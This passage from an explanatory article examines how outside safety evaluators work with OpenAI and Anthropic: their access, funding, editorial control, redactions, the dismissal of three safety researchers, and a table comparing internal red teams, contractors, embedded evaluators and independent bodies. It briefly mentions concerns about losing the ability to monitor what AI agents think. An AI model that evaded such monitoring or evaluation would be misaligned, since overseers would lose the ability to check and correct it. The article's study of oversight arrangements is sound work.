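| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

The assessors have much more access than a chat window provides, but less than an employee has. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx said that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards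 exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the four organisations good choices but notes that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was a main purpose of Amodei's proposal. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire will help OpenAI debug training runs, which is a blue-team duty. If it later assessed a model it had helped to fix, it would be reviewing its own work. An outside evaluator can therefore start with the same development duties that an internal red team may drift into over time.

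Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Disputes that can't be settled at a lower level can go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

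Those last two terms resemble the escalation route that an internal red team needs. They won't force OpenAI to hand over a document, but they make a refusal visible. The pilot was due to start in early December 2026 and run for six weeks, into January 2027. How well the terms work won't be clear until the report is finished.

### Who edits the report

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were seeking strict control over publications as late as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators at work, which might protect secrets but would also show the developers which attacks to prepare for.

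Anthropic told Reuters that this description didn't fit all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve whole reports. It said it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose major redactions.

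Some details that a company has reason to keep secret are also evidence for an evaluator's findings. If a report says that a shop's alert counts refunds per account, a thief learns to spread them over several accounts. If the shop removes that detail, its customers have to take the evaluator's word that the alert is weak. Apollo's terms with OpenAI address part of this problem. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, but it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

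Delaying publication of findings is easier to justify than redacting them, because a company needs time to fix a flaw before attackers read about it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for assessors, including time to fix findings before publication. This is again a case of a company helping to write the rules for its own testing.

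The most direct evidence of pressure comes from the Hugging Face investigation. METR and Redwood told Reuters that they changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI, which also redacted non-public information. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. But they also said that their drafting and editing decisions took account of the risk that a company unhappy with a report might not invite evaluators in after the next serious incident. This pressure came from concern about future access, so it required no threat and would have remained even if they had refused all payment.

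### Three dismissals

Outsiders also depend on employees who will talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood during their investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face incident.

Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, and he denies having shared any. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his reply that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing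 the ability to monitor what its agents think. Wang wrote that OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email, and that she had once had access to it for work, which the IT department had failed to remove.

OpenAI disputes all of this. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three described in their open letter. It said it doesn't fire people for raising concerns and that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. It told the US radio network NPR, in a story carried by KJZZ, that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside group. It gave no further details,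 saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

The public statements aren't enough to decide who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, and it may have good reasons not to publish the evidence. But other employees can't see the evidence either, which is a problem for evaluators. Balesni wrote on X that former colleagues were afraid to speak, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). His claim is a secondhand account from unnamed people. Still, an employee who doesn't know which conversation led to Korbak's dismissal has an obvious reason to say less to the next evaluator, even if OpenAI's account is true.

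### Who controls each kind of tester

The table compares an internal red team, a paid contractor, an embedded evaluator and an independently funded body. The last row describes a body that tests without the company's agreement. The terms vary within each kind, and the entries for internal teams and independent bodies are based partly on reasoning.

| Tester | Access | Payment | Choice of targets | Right to publish |
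|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal red team | Often deep, as the company decides | Salary from the company | The company, unless it gives the team some freedom | Only with the company's consent |
| Paid contractor | Whatever the contract grants, sometimes unreleased models | Fee from the company | The company sets the scope; the tester may be free within it | OpenAI's 2025 terms require written approval |
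| Embedded evaluator | Selected internal systems, documents and staff | Anthropic pays Accenture; Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI | Both sides agree the scope; further access needs the company's consent | Transluce and Apollo write their own reports; OpenAI can seek redactions |
| Independently funded body | The released product, like any customer | The state, donors or a pooled fund | The body itself | The body itself, though the company may close its accounts or sue |

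In every row of the table, the company controls something important. Transluce, for example, is financially independent of OpenAI for this pilot, apart from computing and office costs, but OpenAI approves its staff and decides on its requests for access. An internal team with its own budget and a protected right to choose targets could have more freedom in its daily work than a contractor with a three-day assignment. But it still couldn't work for other clients, as a contractor can, and it would usually have no right to tell the public what it found.

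An independently funded body is independent of a company only while it needs nothing from that company. To test an unreleased model, it has to negotiate access, and it may end up with terms much like a contractor's. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) calls the balance of power between evaluators and AI companies lopsided and notes that no uniform set of rules exists.

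Pooled funding, which Anthropic favours in the long run, would stop a company from punishing an unfavourable report by ending the evaluator's income, but the company could still refuse to let the evaluator back in. A restaurant can't shut out a health inspector, because the law gives the inspector a right to enter. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 gives AI evaluators no such right. The companies pledged to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but the accord is voluntary and doesn't specify how the reviews should work.
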